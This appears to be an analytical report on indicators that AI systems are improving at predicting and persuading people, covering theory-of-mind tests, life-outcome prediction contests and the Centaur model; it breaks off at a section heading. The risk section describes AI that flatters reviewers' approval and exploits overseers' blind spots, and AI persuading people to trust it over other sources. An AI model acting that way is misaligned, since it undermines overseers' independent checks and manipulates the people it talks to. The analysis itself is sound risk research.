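# Signs that AI systems are getting better at predicting and influencing people

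## The question, and what makes an observation a good indicator

Human-modelling ability is an AI system's skill at predicting what people will think, choose or do, and at inferring what they believe or want. Psychologists, advertisers and election campaigns have long pursued the same skill using surveys, experiments and purchase records, with mixed success. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a new kind of predictor because they learn from enormous amounts of human writing and can talk to the person whose choice they are predicting. Some researchers expect AI to predict and steer people much better than any person can, while others think human behaviour is too irregular for that. The evidence comes from laboratory tests, persuasion trials, safety evaluations, fraud records and advertising results.

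### Three abilities that come apart

Predicting what someone will choose, inferring what they believe or want, and changing what they do are separate abilities. Each can improve without the others, so a measurement of one is often poor evidence about the rest.

Inferring what someone believes is a different skill from predicting how they will act on it, and a model can do the first and still fail at the second. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks up the can in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model is asked whether Mary knows about the mould, and whether she will pay for the can or report it. Anyone who sees that she doesn't know should also see that she will pay. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, answered 98.5% of the questions about knowledge correctly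 but only 64.4% of the questions about behaviour, where guessing would score 50%. When the researchers reminded another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, of its own answer about what the character knew, its behaviour score rose from 67.0% to 96.9%, so it had been failing to use something it could already infer. All these models are old by the standards of December 2026, and current ones may do better.

Prediction can also succeed with no inference about minds at all. In a classic test for children, Sally puts a marble in a basket, somebody moves it to a box while she isn't watching, and the child has to say where Sally will look. As Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, point out, the rule that people look for things where they last saw them gives the right answer, and the rule makes no mention of beliefs. ("Theory of mind" is the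 psychologists' term for attributing beliefs and intentions to others.)

An accurate prediction also doesn't always help anyone influence the outcome. *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (Martin, Hofman and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a film's opening weekend, which strongly predicts its total takings but doesn't help a studio work out how to make a successful film.

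Finally, an AI system can influence people without being good at working out what they think. Moore and colleagues had persuaders try to win a target over to one of three policy proposals by choosing which facts to reveal. In the harder version, the persuader had to ask questions to find out what the target knew and valued. Against a computer program that responded only to relevant facts, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 succeeded 6% of the time, no better than chance, while human persuaders succeeded 29% of the time. Against human targets playing the same role, o3 succeeded 51% of the time and human persuaders 34%. With fewer than 50 games on each side, o3's lead over human persuaders could be due to chance, but its jump from 6% to 51% is too large for that. Human targets may have volunteered information that the program did not, and they may have responded to rhetoric. Either way, o3 persuaded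 people without the skill at drawing out hidden beliefs that it needed to persuade the program.

### Two rival hypotheses

The tractability hypothesis is the view that AI can come to predict and influence human choices far better than people can today. Its defenders attribute today's errors to limited data and weak models, and expect the errors to keep shrinking as both improve. The rival view, the limit hypothesis, is that predictions of human choice are already close to the best anyone will achieve, so more data and larger models will bring only small gains. On either view, accuracy has some ceiling, if only because people answer the same question differently on different days. The two hypotheses differ on how far today's predictors are below that ceiling.

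Martin and colleagues give the same two explanations for failed social predictions in general: either the data and methods were insufficient, or the outcome was partly random. They then tried to predict how widely posts would spread on Twitter, using unusually detailed data on users, content and past successes. Their best model explained less than half of the variation. They concluded from simulations that the realistic limit was probably not far above their model's performance.

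Birhane (2022), in *Automating Ambiguity*, goes further and contends that people and social systems are "unpredictable in principle". Following the complexity theorist Paul Cilliers, Birhane argues that nobody can compress a complex system, so a proper model of one would have to be as complex as the system itself. But Birhane also grants that people have habits and fairly stable patterns. The argument rules out a perfect model, but not one that predicts people better than any human judge, which is all the tractability hypothesis needs.

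Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to confident claims about the limits of prediction. They divide forecast error into the parts caused by badly measured inputs, a badly measured outcome and a model of the wrong form, plus a remainder that is true randomness. Nobody can tell how large the random part is until the other errors are removed, and nobody knows what data will become collectible. "Unpredictable" therefore only ever means unpredictable with the information at hand. This seems right, but it's awkward for both sides. Skeptics can't show that a limit is permanent, and defenders of tractability can always appeal to data that nobody has gathered yet, which makes their hypothesis very hard to refute.

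The trend in accuracy is more informative than any single level, since a model that explains 40% of the variation in some choice is compatible with either hypothesis. If accuracy stalled while data and computing power grew many times over, that would favour the limit hypothesis, and steady gains would favour its rival. Prediction and influence are separable abilities, so prediction might also flatten out while influence kept growing, perhaps just because people spend more hours talking to machines.

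### Why the answer matters for AI risk

Ramana Kumar, then at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gave an early statement of the concern in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They imagine asking an advanced AI system to design a city's transit network. People check the design by judging whether it looks good. If the system has a good model of transit and no model of people, a design that looks good probably is good. If the system also has an accurate model of what people approve of, it may produce a design that suits the reviewers rather than the passengers, and their approval is then no longer an independent check on the design.

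Their other main worry was that a malfunctioning system with a good psychological model of its overseers can work out which mistakes the overseers are likely to make and what they will overlook. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," they wrote. They asked for more research on AI that works without human models, but admitted this would be hard, because human preferences are the main source of information about what a useful system should do. They also noted that a system trained on human text and video is much more likely to acquire human models than one trained in an artificial environment. The leading systems of 2026 are trained on such human data.

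How worrying this is depends partly on which of the two hypotheses is right. If models can keep getting better at predicting and influencing people's choices, human oversight weakens as they improve. If they are already near the limit, overseers keep more of their independence. But fooling a reviewer may be much easier than predicting the course of someone's life, so even the limit hypothesis is only partly reassuring.

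In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Beth Barnes (2021) asked whether powerful persuasion might arrive before AI capable of long-range strategic planning, so that societies would have to cope with it as a separate problem. It might, because persuasion happens over minutes or hours, which gives developers quick, cheap feedback. At $20 an hour, $100 million buys 30 million ten-minute conversations with people who then report their opinions. But evolution should have left people fairly resistant to manipulation by strangers, and political canvassing has small effects, if any.

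In Barnes's strongest case, people are warned that an AI may lie to them and show them faked images. They talk to it for as long as they like, and afterwards about half of them trust it above their other sources for at least the next few days. Barnes gave a 15% chance that this would be feasible at least a year before strategic planning AI, given something like $100 million of dedicated effort. The estimate was 30% for each of two milder cases, an AI companion with roughly the influence of an opinionated partner and an assistant that people trust over their friends. Barnes called the numbers "very made-up" and put the whole threat at perhaps a tenth the size of the standard worry about AI systems pursuing goals of their own.

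Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a bolder forecast about the same ordering on 25 October 2023. He expected AI to reach superhuman persuasion well before superhuman general intelligence, and thought this might lead to "some very strange outcomes" (post reproduced in Tadepalli, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, 2026). Two years later his worry had shifted towards accidental persuasion. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he described a model that talks to the whole world and, without anyone intending it, "subtly convinces you of something". The host, the economist Tyler Cowen, was less concerned, saying "as a professor, I find people pretty hard to persuade, actually", and Altman replied that he hoped Cowen was right.

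### Leading and lagging indicators

That exchange only compares one impression with another. Measurements could be better evidence, if they arrive in time. A leading indicator changes before the outcome it is used to predict, and a lagging indicator changes after it. For instance, the number of building permits rises before the number of finished houses does.

Suppose the outcome is large-scale manipulation of consumers or voters. A model's scores at predicting people, tasks or answers it was not trained on (held-out prediction) could rise well before anyone used the skill. Annual fraud losses lag because criminals have to adopt the tool, victims have to pay and then report the fraud, and an agency has to add up the reports. But whether an indicator leads or lags depends on the outcome. A persuasion trial lags the ability it measures, since the model must already exist, but it may lead the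 use of that ability outside the laboratory.

The drawback of early warning is that the harm may never follow, because many steps lie between a laboratory score and real-world harm, and any of them can fail. Tadepalli argues that this has already happened with political persuasion, where AI is more persuasive than people in studies but has had little visible effect on elections.

### The likelihood ratio

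The likelihood ratio is a way of stating how strongly an observation bears on the question. It is the number of times more probable the observation is under one hypothesis than under its rival. To use it, start with the odds you gave the hypothesis beforehand and multiply:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a planner thinks the tractability hypothesis has a 25% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 3. The planner picks a fixed test of predicting unseen people's choices and asks whether the best model's error will fall by a fifth within a year. The planner judges this 60% likely if human choice is tractable and 20% likely if prediction is near its limit, so the likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. (The figures are invented to show the arithmetic.) If the error does fall by a fifth, the planner should multiply the odds by 3, which makes them even and gives the hypothesis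 a 50% chance.

If the error doesn't fall that far, that result is half as likely under tractability (40%) as under the limit hypothesis (80%). The planner's odds on tractability then drop to 1 to 6, a probability of about 14%. It helps to write the percentages down in advance, because almost any result can be made to look expected afterwards.

An observation can be striking and still have a likelihood ratio close to one. For example, finding that an AI system persuades about as well as an ordinary canvasser should hardly change anyone's view, because the finding is roughly as likely under either hypothesis. Signals may also share a cause, and multiplying their ratios would then count the same evidence twice.

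### Four tests for a signal

The hard part is choosing sensible probabilities. For any signal, they depend on whether it measures human-modelling ability or something else, whether it changes early, whether people measure it the same way each year, and whether anyone can game it.

The most common mistake with an indicator is misjudging what it measures. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, recognised what characters in the SimpleToM stories knew 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted their behaviour only 28.9% of the time. Its overall score of 51.5%, which looks like guessing, described neither skill. Persuasion trials have a similar weakness, since a model may win with memorised arguments or new facts and no particular insight into the listener. Fraud losses can also rise because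 criminals send more messages, even if the messages are no cleverer than before.

Timing affects a signal's usefulness more than it affects its likelihood ratio. A national loss figure might be quite strong evidence but reach a planner two years after the decision it should have informed.

An indicator has to be measured consistently for its results to show a trend. Martin and colleagues found that studies of online popularity differed so much in their data, targets and metrics that it was "essentially impossible" to tell whether prediction was improving. Theory-of-mind tests can have the same problem. Gu and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on SimpleToM and recorded 54.6% on the questions about whether a character had acted reasonably, while Saxena and colleagues later recorded 26.2%. The model and the questions were nominally the same, so the difference presumably comes from prompting and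 scoring, and treating the two figures as a trend would wrongly suggest a sharp decline.

Scores can be gamed. Kumar and Garrabrant compare a student who studies the material with one who studies past exam papers. The second student's mark reflects skill at passing exams, and the higher it is, the less it shows about their knowledge of the subject. A developer can raise a model's score in the same way by training it on published psychology experiments, which is why held-out data matter. A company that has promised costly safeguards above a certain score has the opposite incentive, to come in just under it. Measures that rely on asking people have another weakness because, as Barnes observes, what people say they believe straight after a conversation isn't necessarily what they believe. A system good enough at modelling people could learn to elicit the right answers on a questionnaire without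 changing their behaviour.

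## How much of human choice could be predicted at all

A score for predicting people means little until you know the best score anyone could get. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, point out that predicting whether a share price will rise or fall with 55% accuracy is very impressive, but the same accuracy would be very poor for predicting the movement of the Earth. A score therefore can't be evidence for either the tractability hypothesis or the limit hypothesis until someone has estimated the best possible score.

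### The noise ceiling

Researchers usually estimate how predictable people's answers are by asking them the same questions twice. Suppose people repeat 80% of their answers when they retake a questionnaire two weeks later. It seems unfair to expect a model to agree with them more often than they agree with themselves, so researchers often treat 80% as the best possible score, or noise ceiling, and divide the model's accuracy by it. A model that matches 68% of the answers then scores 0.68 / 0.80 = 0.85, or 85% of people's self-consistency.

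Dividing a predictor's accuracy by people's self-consistency hides how much of the score requires no knowledge of the individual. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked 1,052 adults questions from a long-running American social survey, then repeated the questions two weeks later. People gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. Predicting the most common answer for everybody was right 59.3% of the time, so a predictor that treats everyone as identical would score 75% after the division.

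Self-consistency isn't a strict ceiling on accuracy either. Suppose everyone has a usual answer to a yes/no question and gives it 89% of the time. Two answers from the same person agree when both are usual or both are unusual, which happens 0.89² + 0.11² = 80% of the time. But a model that always predicts the usual answer is right 89% of the time, so the model with 68% accuracy has reached only 76% of what is possible. Suppose instead that 60% of people never change their answer and the other 40% toss a coin. On average, people still repeat their answers 80% of the time, but no model can be more than 80% accurate. Researchers can't distinguish between these cases from the retest figure alone.

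### Completeness

Fudenberg and his co-authors fix the problem of the easy marks by measuring progress from a baseline. They define a model's completeness as

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − lowest achievable error)

A model no better than the baseline scores 0, and one that captures everything predictable scores 1. In the survey by Park and colleagues, the best simulation not trained on other participants' answers matched 72.8% of responses. The baseline was 59.3% and self-consistency was 79.5%, so the simulation reached 92% of self-consistency but scored only (72.8 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.67.

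Fudenberg and colleagues applied the measure to standard theories of risky choice. They used data from an earlier experiment in which 179 students in Zurich stated the smallest certain payment they would prefer to each of 50 lotteries. The baseline prediction was the lottery's average payout. The researchers estimated the lowest achievable error with a lookup table, which predicts each answer as the average of the other answers for the same lottery. There were 8,906 answers to only 50 lotteries, so no rule that uses just the prizes and their probabilities could do much better than the table.

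| Predictor | Average squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout (baseline) | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility theory | 99.67 | 11% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

For prospect theory, the calculation is (103.81 − 67.38) / (103.81 − 65.58) = 36.43 / 38.23, or 95%. Expected utility theory, the textbook account of a rational gambler, captured only a ninth of what was predictable. Prospect theory, which allows for people treating losses differently from gains and distorting probabilities, left little for a better theory to add. Even the lookup table's error was 63% of the baseline's, mostly because different students gave different answers to the same lottery and the table makes one prediction for all of them, so a nearly complete theory can still predict individuals badly.

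A theory can also be far from complete even when there is little to predict. When people tried to type random sequences of heads and tails, the better of two theories about their mistakes was only 14% complete. But the lookup table itself cut the error only from 0.25 to 0.2441, so even a complete theory would barely have improved predictions of what people typed.

Completeness also depends on which tests the researcher picks. A model of how people play unfamiliar games was 68% complete on one set of games and 97% complete on another, in which one move was much better than the rest against a random opponent. A very flexible theory can also get a high score because it could have fitted almost any data. The 2026 paper *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* therefore proposes scoring a theory on the whole range of predictions it makes, whereas the original measure uses only its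 best-fitting version.

### The Fragile Families Challenge

Lotteries and coin tosses involve small decisions made on the spot. The best-known evidence on whole lives comes from the Fragile Families Challenge, a 2017 contest based on a study that followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. The 160 teams used 12,942 variables, collected between each child's birth and age nine, to predict six outcomes at age fifteen: the child's grades and perseverance, whether the household had suffered material hardship or eviction, and whether an adult in it had lost a job or taken job training.

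The contest scored predictions by R-squared, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than guessing the average. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists the best scores, including 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for losing a job. The winners were only slightly better than a simple benchmark model.

This looks like strong support for the limit hypothesis, but the Challenge measured how well the entrants did and left the ceiling unknown. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split the error into two parts:

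prediction error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the spread of outcomes among people who look identical in the data. Learning error is the gap between the model's prediction and the true average for those people. Adding more families would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. Adding more variables about each family would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error, because the model would have more combinations to learn. The teams had only 2,121 families to learn from, and even if all 12,942 variables had been yes/no questions, the possible combinations would have far outnumbered all the people who have ever lived. The low scores could therefore reflect unpredictable lives or too few families.

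To find out what the models had missed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families. One girl's father had died after the last survey the teams could use, and her schoolwork collapsed. A boy at an online school had spent one term working in the basement, where he played video games. His grade average was 1.75, while the best model had predicted 3.15. No amount of data from before age nine would have revealed either event.

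Many such accidents can happen in six years, and being laid off is not a choice. The Challenge is therefore weak evidence about whether an AI system could predict or change a decision someone will make later the same day.

### Do better models or richer data help?

In October 2026, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues returned to the same study in *Machine Learning Models … Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes*. They tried to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R-squared was 0.03, and for the typical outcome the models improved on a single-variable regression by only 0.01. A few outcomes were much more predictable, such as household income (0.53) and whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63). The models used conventional methods, and it is not yet known how newer ones would do on the same data.

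Several groups think newer methods could do better. *LifeSentence* (2026) describes a system that writes each event in a person's life as a sentence and trains an existing language model on those sentences, so the model doesn't have to learn about the world from scratch. *The Book of Life approach* (Verhagen, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes software that turns a person's scattered records into a single text, which keeps detail that a table of variables would lose.

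*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch contest that tested both ideas. In it, 147 researchers predicted which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the next three years. Some teams used official registers covering about six million people, and others used a survey with known outcomes for only 1,382 people. The organisers scored the predictions on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the people who had a child and penalises false alarms.

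Better models didn't help much. On the registers, a language model trained on written-out life histories scored 0.57, and a standard method that combines many decision trees scored 0.59. The top five models all missed the same 21% of people who had a child, which suggests that the registers lacked the information needed to identify them. Adding people beyond about 100,000 brought only marginal gains. The contest took place in 2024, though, and language models have improved a lot since.

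Richer data did help. The best survey model scored 0.76, despite using data on a tiny fraction as many people. Part of its lead came from births being more common in the survey sample, but it also predicted better when the researchers compared the two models on the same individuals. Much of the advantage came from asking people whether and when they intended to have children. A model using only those answers scored 0.64. People also tell chatbots about their plans, so the companies that run them may already hold the kind of data the registers lacked.

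Sivak and colleagues also estimated a ceiling on predictive accuracy, which the Fragile Families Challenge never had. They simulated couples who all know whether they want a child and act on it, leaving only conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure to chance. Even then, the best possible F1 was between 0.86 and 0.94 for the survey and between 0.88 and 0.96 for the registers. Real couples split up, change their minds or put off having children, so the true ceiling is probably lower, and the gap between it and actual predictions smaller, than these figures suggest.

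### When more data looks like better modelling

How accurate predictions can be depends on the information available to the predictor, as well as the noise in people's answers. A model given only age must make the same prediction for two women of the same age, but it could make different predictions if it had their plans. When new information distinguishes such people, the lowest achievable error falls, and an unchanged theory can seem to have improved.

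This happened with the Zurich lotteries. Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the students into three groups by their answers to five of the lotteries and fitted prospect theory to each group separately. Its error on the other lotteries was 57.14, about 15% lower than before. But the lookup table's error also fell, from 65.58 to 55.45, so the theory was still about as complete as before (96%). The predictions improved because the researchers had more information about each student, not because they had discovered anything new about how people treat risk.

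Separating the two causes requires changing one at a time. Park and colleagues did this with an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, and a record of each person's survey answers and a two-hour interview. Training the model on other participants' answers to the target questions, with the personal record held fixed, raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. Replacing basic demographic facts with the full record, with the training held fixed, raised accuracy from 62.2% to 75.2%, about twice the gain from training.

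However, adding more information about a person quickly brings diminishing returns. When the researchers deleted 80% of each interview, the accuracy of a stronger model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. In games played for real money, the full record didn't improve Claude's predictions. Its average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.28 for predicting the average choice. People's own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again, so there was some room for improvement. Either the interviews and surveys contained little about how people behave when money is at stake, or the model failed to use it.

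### Which pattern would favour which hypothesis

If researchers repeat a test every year with the same questions and the same information about each person, the ceiling stays the same. If the best score keeps rising towards it, models are getting better at using that information, which favours tractability if the gap was large to begin with. Closing the last 5% of prospect theory's gap would fit either hypothesis. A plateau well below the ceiling, lasting through several generations of much stronger models, would favour the limit hypothesis. The plateau would be weaker evidence if the ceiling came from a simulation as generous as the Dutch one, because the real ceiling might be lower and the models might already have reached it.

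The third possibility is that the ceiling rises as companies collect new kinds of data. Under the limit hypothesis, more data will bring only small gains, so a large rise would count against it even if the models were no better than before. Researchers could check whether the data caused the rise by giving last year's model this year's data. If it improves as much as the new model did, the gain came from the data, and a planner should worry more about who holds personal records than about the next model release. Even the noise ceiling could rise, since some of the answers that people change within two weeks presumably reflect moods and events that a phone or a chatbot could detect.

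Most of the evidence so far comes from single points in time. The Dutch registers could provide a trend, because the government updates them continuously and, as Sivak and colleagues suggest, researchers can repeat the same task for later years. If a current language model scored 0.75 on the registers where its predecessor scored 0.57, that would be hard to reconcile with the limit hypothesis. Another score just under 0.6 would suggest that the registers contain little more information that could improve predictions.

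## Predicting the choices of unseen people in laboratory tasks

Laboratory tasks avoid one weakness of population registers, because the researcher knows everything a participant saw before making a choice. The behavioural scientist Ido Erev and colleagues have used such tasks to run choice prediction competitions. The organisers publish people's choices between some gambles, entrants use them to build models, and the organisers score each model on gambles the entrants haven't seen. The competitions used at most a few hundred gambles, too few for a neural network to learn much without help from psychological theory.

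In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues published a far larger study in *Science*. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) reports that their neural network, trained on about 13,000 gambling problems, captured regularities that all 21 existing theories had missed. It also rediscovered the S-shaped curve that prospect theory uses to describe how people value gains and losses. But the network could predict only choices between gambles, and any other kind of task would have needed a new model.

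### How Centaur works

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to replace the many specialised models with a single one, which they called Centaur. They first assembled Psych-101, a set of 160 experiments in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices. It includes gambles from Erev's 2018 competition and from Peterson's study, along with memory tests, slot-machine games and categorisation puzzles. The team rewrote each participant's session as a plain-English transcript containing the instructions, what the person saw, which key they pressed and what happened next. For example, the transcript of a slot-machine game describes two machines, labelled B and C, then records that the participant pressed C and lost 8 points, pressed B and got nothing, and so on.

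The team then took Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta with 70 billion adjustable numbers (parameters), and trained it further on the transcripts. Changing every parameter would have been expensive, so they froze them all and added small trainable components called low-rank adapters. A language model does most of its work by multiplying by large tables of numbers, or matrices. An adapter leaves the original matrix W alone and learns a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices:

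new matrix = W + B × A

If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, an unrestricted correction would contain about 67 million numbers. Centaur's adapters have rank 8, so B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, and together they contain about 131,000 numbers. Across the whole model, the adapters increased the number of parameters by 0.15%.

During training, the model read each transcript and assigned a probability to every possible next piece of text. Wherever a person had pressed a key, training adjusted the adapters to make that key more probable. Errors in predicting the rest of the text didn't affect the adapters, so they learned only to predict people's responses. One pass through the data took about five days on a single graphics processor.

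Centaur predicts a new participant's next choice by reading that person's session up to that point. It can therefore use their earlier choices in the same task, even though that person was not in the training data.

### Negative log-likelihood

The usual score for such predictions is the negative log-likelihood (NLL) per choice. It uses only the probability that the model gave to the option the person actually chose:

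NLL = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability of the chosen option)

Here N is the number of choices. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect. Suppose someone makes three choices between two options, and a model gives the chosen options probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The three terms are 0.22, 0.51 and 1.20, which average 0.65. Giving every option a probability of 0.5 would score 0.69, so this model is barely better than guessing, mostly because of its one bad prediction. Confident mistakes raise the score even more. A probability of 0.01 for the chosen option adds a term of 4.6, and a probability of zero makes the whole score infinite.

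Guessing scores worse when there are more options (1.10 for three), so scores from different tasks aren't directly comparable.

### Four tests of generalisation

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on data increasingly unlike its training data. They compared it with the original Llama and, where they could, with a model that psychologists had built for the task.

| What was new | Centaur | Llama 3.1 70B | Specialised model |
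|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Task structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Domain | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

The team trained Centaur on data from 90% of the people in each experiment and tested it on the other 10%. It beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. When the scores are converted to probabilities, Centaur typically gave a 64% chance (e^−0.44) to the option a person chose, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama.

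Psych-101 includes a game in which players take a spaceship to one of two planets and ask an alien for treasure. To test a changed cover story, the team used a version with magic carpets. For the changed structure, they used a game with three options. Psych-101 has similar games with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The specialised model scored 0.98 on this game, hardly better than guessing, so Llama's 0.62 is the more useful comparison.

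The new domain was logical reasoning, and the team had deliberately kept all studies of it out of Psych-101. The questions were based on the American law school admission test. Centaur typically assigned a 19% probability to the answer a person chose, and Llama assigned 15%.

This last test is the most relevant to the tractability hypothesis, because an AI system that talks to the public will keep encountering decisions for which nobody has collected thousands of earlier examples. A model can do well on unseen participants just by learning what people usually do in a familiar experiment. Centaur's lead over Llama means that something it learned from other tasks carried over to logic questions. But 19% leaves a lot unpredicted, and without a ceiling for that experiment, it's unclear how much of the rest anyone could predict. One new domain would also be weak evidence by itself, although Centaur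 did well on six further types of experiment absent from its training data, including moral dilemmas and economic games.

### Does Centaur use the task, or only past choices?

People tend to repeat themselves or alternate, so a list of someone's past key presses helps predict the next one even if you don't know what the keys do. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) argues that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. Xie and Zhu found that Centaur could beat specialised models even when the transcript contained no task. On other tasks, removing the record of past choices made Centaur do worse than those models.

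Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four after Liu and Ding deleted the instructions, and on two after they deleted everything except the key presses. When they replaced the instructions with an order to press J every time, Centaur still predicted the participants' actual choices. Liu and Ding concluded that it doesn't truly understand instructions.

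The result with the misleading instruction seems to me a weak criticism of Centaur's forecasting. The participant in the transcript plainly wasn't pressing J every time, and a good forecaster should discount an instruction that the person is ignoring.

The results with deleted text are harder to dismiss. They suggest that part of Centaur's score comes from habits visible in a participant's earlier choices, which would not help it predict someone whose earlier choices it had not been given.

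The most thorough check covers 27 experiments. Oh and Gobet trained smaller models on Psych-101 in the same way as Centaur, then removed information from the transcripts in stages. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived:

retention = (guessing NLL − NLL with text removed) / (guessing NLL − original NLL)

If guessing scores 0.69, for example, and deleting text worsens a model's score from 0.44 to 0.48, the model retains 0.21 / 0.25 = 84% of its advantage over guessing. The average they found after deleting the instructions was also 84%, which agrees with Liu and Ding. But when they also replaced the details of what people saw and won with placeholders such as "some points", retention fell to −12%, which is worse than guessing. With only the choices and a minimal list of the available keys, it was −26%. So past choices alone were not enough on average, although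 they were enough on the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu examined.

These figures may overstate how much the models depend on the details, because the models had never seen transcripts full of placeholders and some of the drop could come from the unfamiliar text. Retraining them on the stripped transcripts would show how much information the past choices contain.

For its article *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* (2026), Live Science asked Centaur's developers about Liu and Ding's findings but had received no answer by the time it published.

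### Running the model without human data

When Centaur predicts a recorded session, it sees what the person actually did after each prediction. Its mistakes can accumulate if it has to play the whole game itself, and Binz and colleagues ran this harder test on three tasks. In a game with two slot machines, Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. In the spaceship game, it reproduced the mixture of strategies found among human players, as well as their average. In a task about guessing other players' moves, it guessed human moves correctly 64% of the time but an artificial player's moves only 35% of the time, and people are also worse at guessing the artificial player's moves.

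Some critics in Science (2025) pointed out that Centaur could recall far more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the developers never tested the model severely, and that simple changes to an experiment or absurd instructions make it behave in wildly implausible ways.

Minitaur, a version of Centaur with 8 billion parameters, can predict people's choices well without behaving like them. *S1CogBench* (Hou, 2026) found that it predicted choices in the two-machine game almost as well as a learning model fitted to that game (0.409 against 0.400, where lower is better). But when Minitaur played another game, where the better of two options changed from time to time, it picked the same option on all 800 trials. It gave that option a probability of between 56% and 93%, so choosing at random according to those probabilities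 would have produced some switching.

This matters more for influence than for forecasting. Anyone using a model to plan a long conversation would need it to simulate a listener realistically for many turns, and a model that predicts a person's next choice well may not be able to do that.

### Prediction and understanding

Some psychologists object that Centaur would explain nothing even if it predicted perfectly. In The New York Times (2025), the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest called prediction "a red herring" because the developers hadn't based the model on any theory of cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes Centaur as a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Binz agreed that Centaur didn't yet provide a new theory of the mind, but hoped it would serve as a benchmark for theories.

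The Centaur paper includes an example of how that could work. The team asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to explain how people chose between two products with ratings from several experts. They turned its explanation into a formal model, then looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the new model didn't. They found that people sometimes preferred the product with fewer good ratings if a more reliable expert had liked it. Allowing for this improved the formal model's score from 181.7 to 71.7 on a measure where lower is better, about the same as Centaur's 72.5. People could still read and understand the revised model.

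The tractability hypothesis concerns prediction and influence, so it could be true even if nobody learned why the predictions worked. Trusting a model in unfamiliar situations is riskier without an explanation, but tests on new domains measure that risk directly.

### What has followed in 2026

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced Psych-201, a larger dataset with 25,906,599 responses from 208,021 participants. Centaur still did better than the model it was built from on the dataset's new tasks, by an average of 0.28 standard deviations.

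Oh and Gobet found that Centaur's size contributed little to its accuracy on familiar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match it on unseen participants if the adapters were large enough. Eight models of different sizes all scored between 0.509 and 0.537, possibly because they were close to the noise ceiling or because this training method could not improve them further. On 18 experiments from outside the training data, the same models scored between 0.788 and 1.033, and the largest in each family did best. Familiar tasks therefore no longer provide much evidence about the two hypotheses, but accuracy on new tasks still rises with model size, as the tractability hypothesis predicts.

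CORE, an even smaller model, did well on familiar tasks. Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, built it from established psychological principles, such as learning from prediction errors and forgetting. It has 452,608 parameters, about 150,000 times fewer than Centaur. On held-out sessions from Psych-201, its score works out at 0.44 per choice, compared with 0.65 for Centaur. CORE had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on other participants in the same studies, while Centaur had trained only on Psych-101. When CORE was run as a participant in the experiments, it reproduced 50 of 67 published effects, including all 11 about exploration but only 7 of 12 about language and social judgement.

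CORE has no information about the world beyond the transcripts. If such a model can predict people's choices well in most laboratory tasks, an AI system's high score on those tasks is weak evidence that it could predict a purchase or a vote, where knowledge of the world presumably matters a great deal.

*Cross-Centaur* (2026) describes a model that predicts someone's choices in one task from their behaviour in a different one, which is closer to what an advertiser or a persuader would need. The model beat Centaur in all four reported comparisons, scoring 0.77 against 0.93 in one of them (lower is better). But shuffling the records of earlier behaviour worsened that 0.77 only to 0.80, so most of the lead seems to come from training on the tasks rather than from information about the individual.

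### Do unmodified models now match Centaur?

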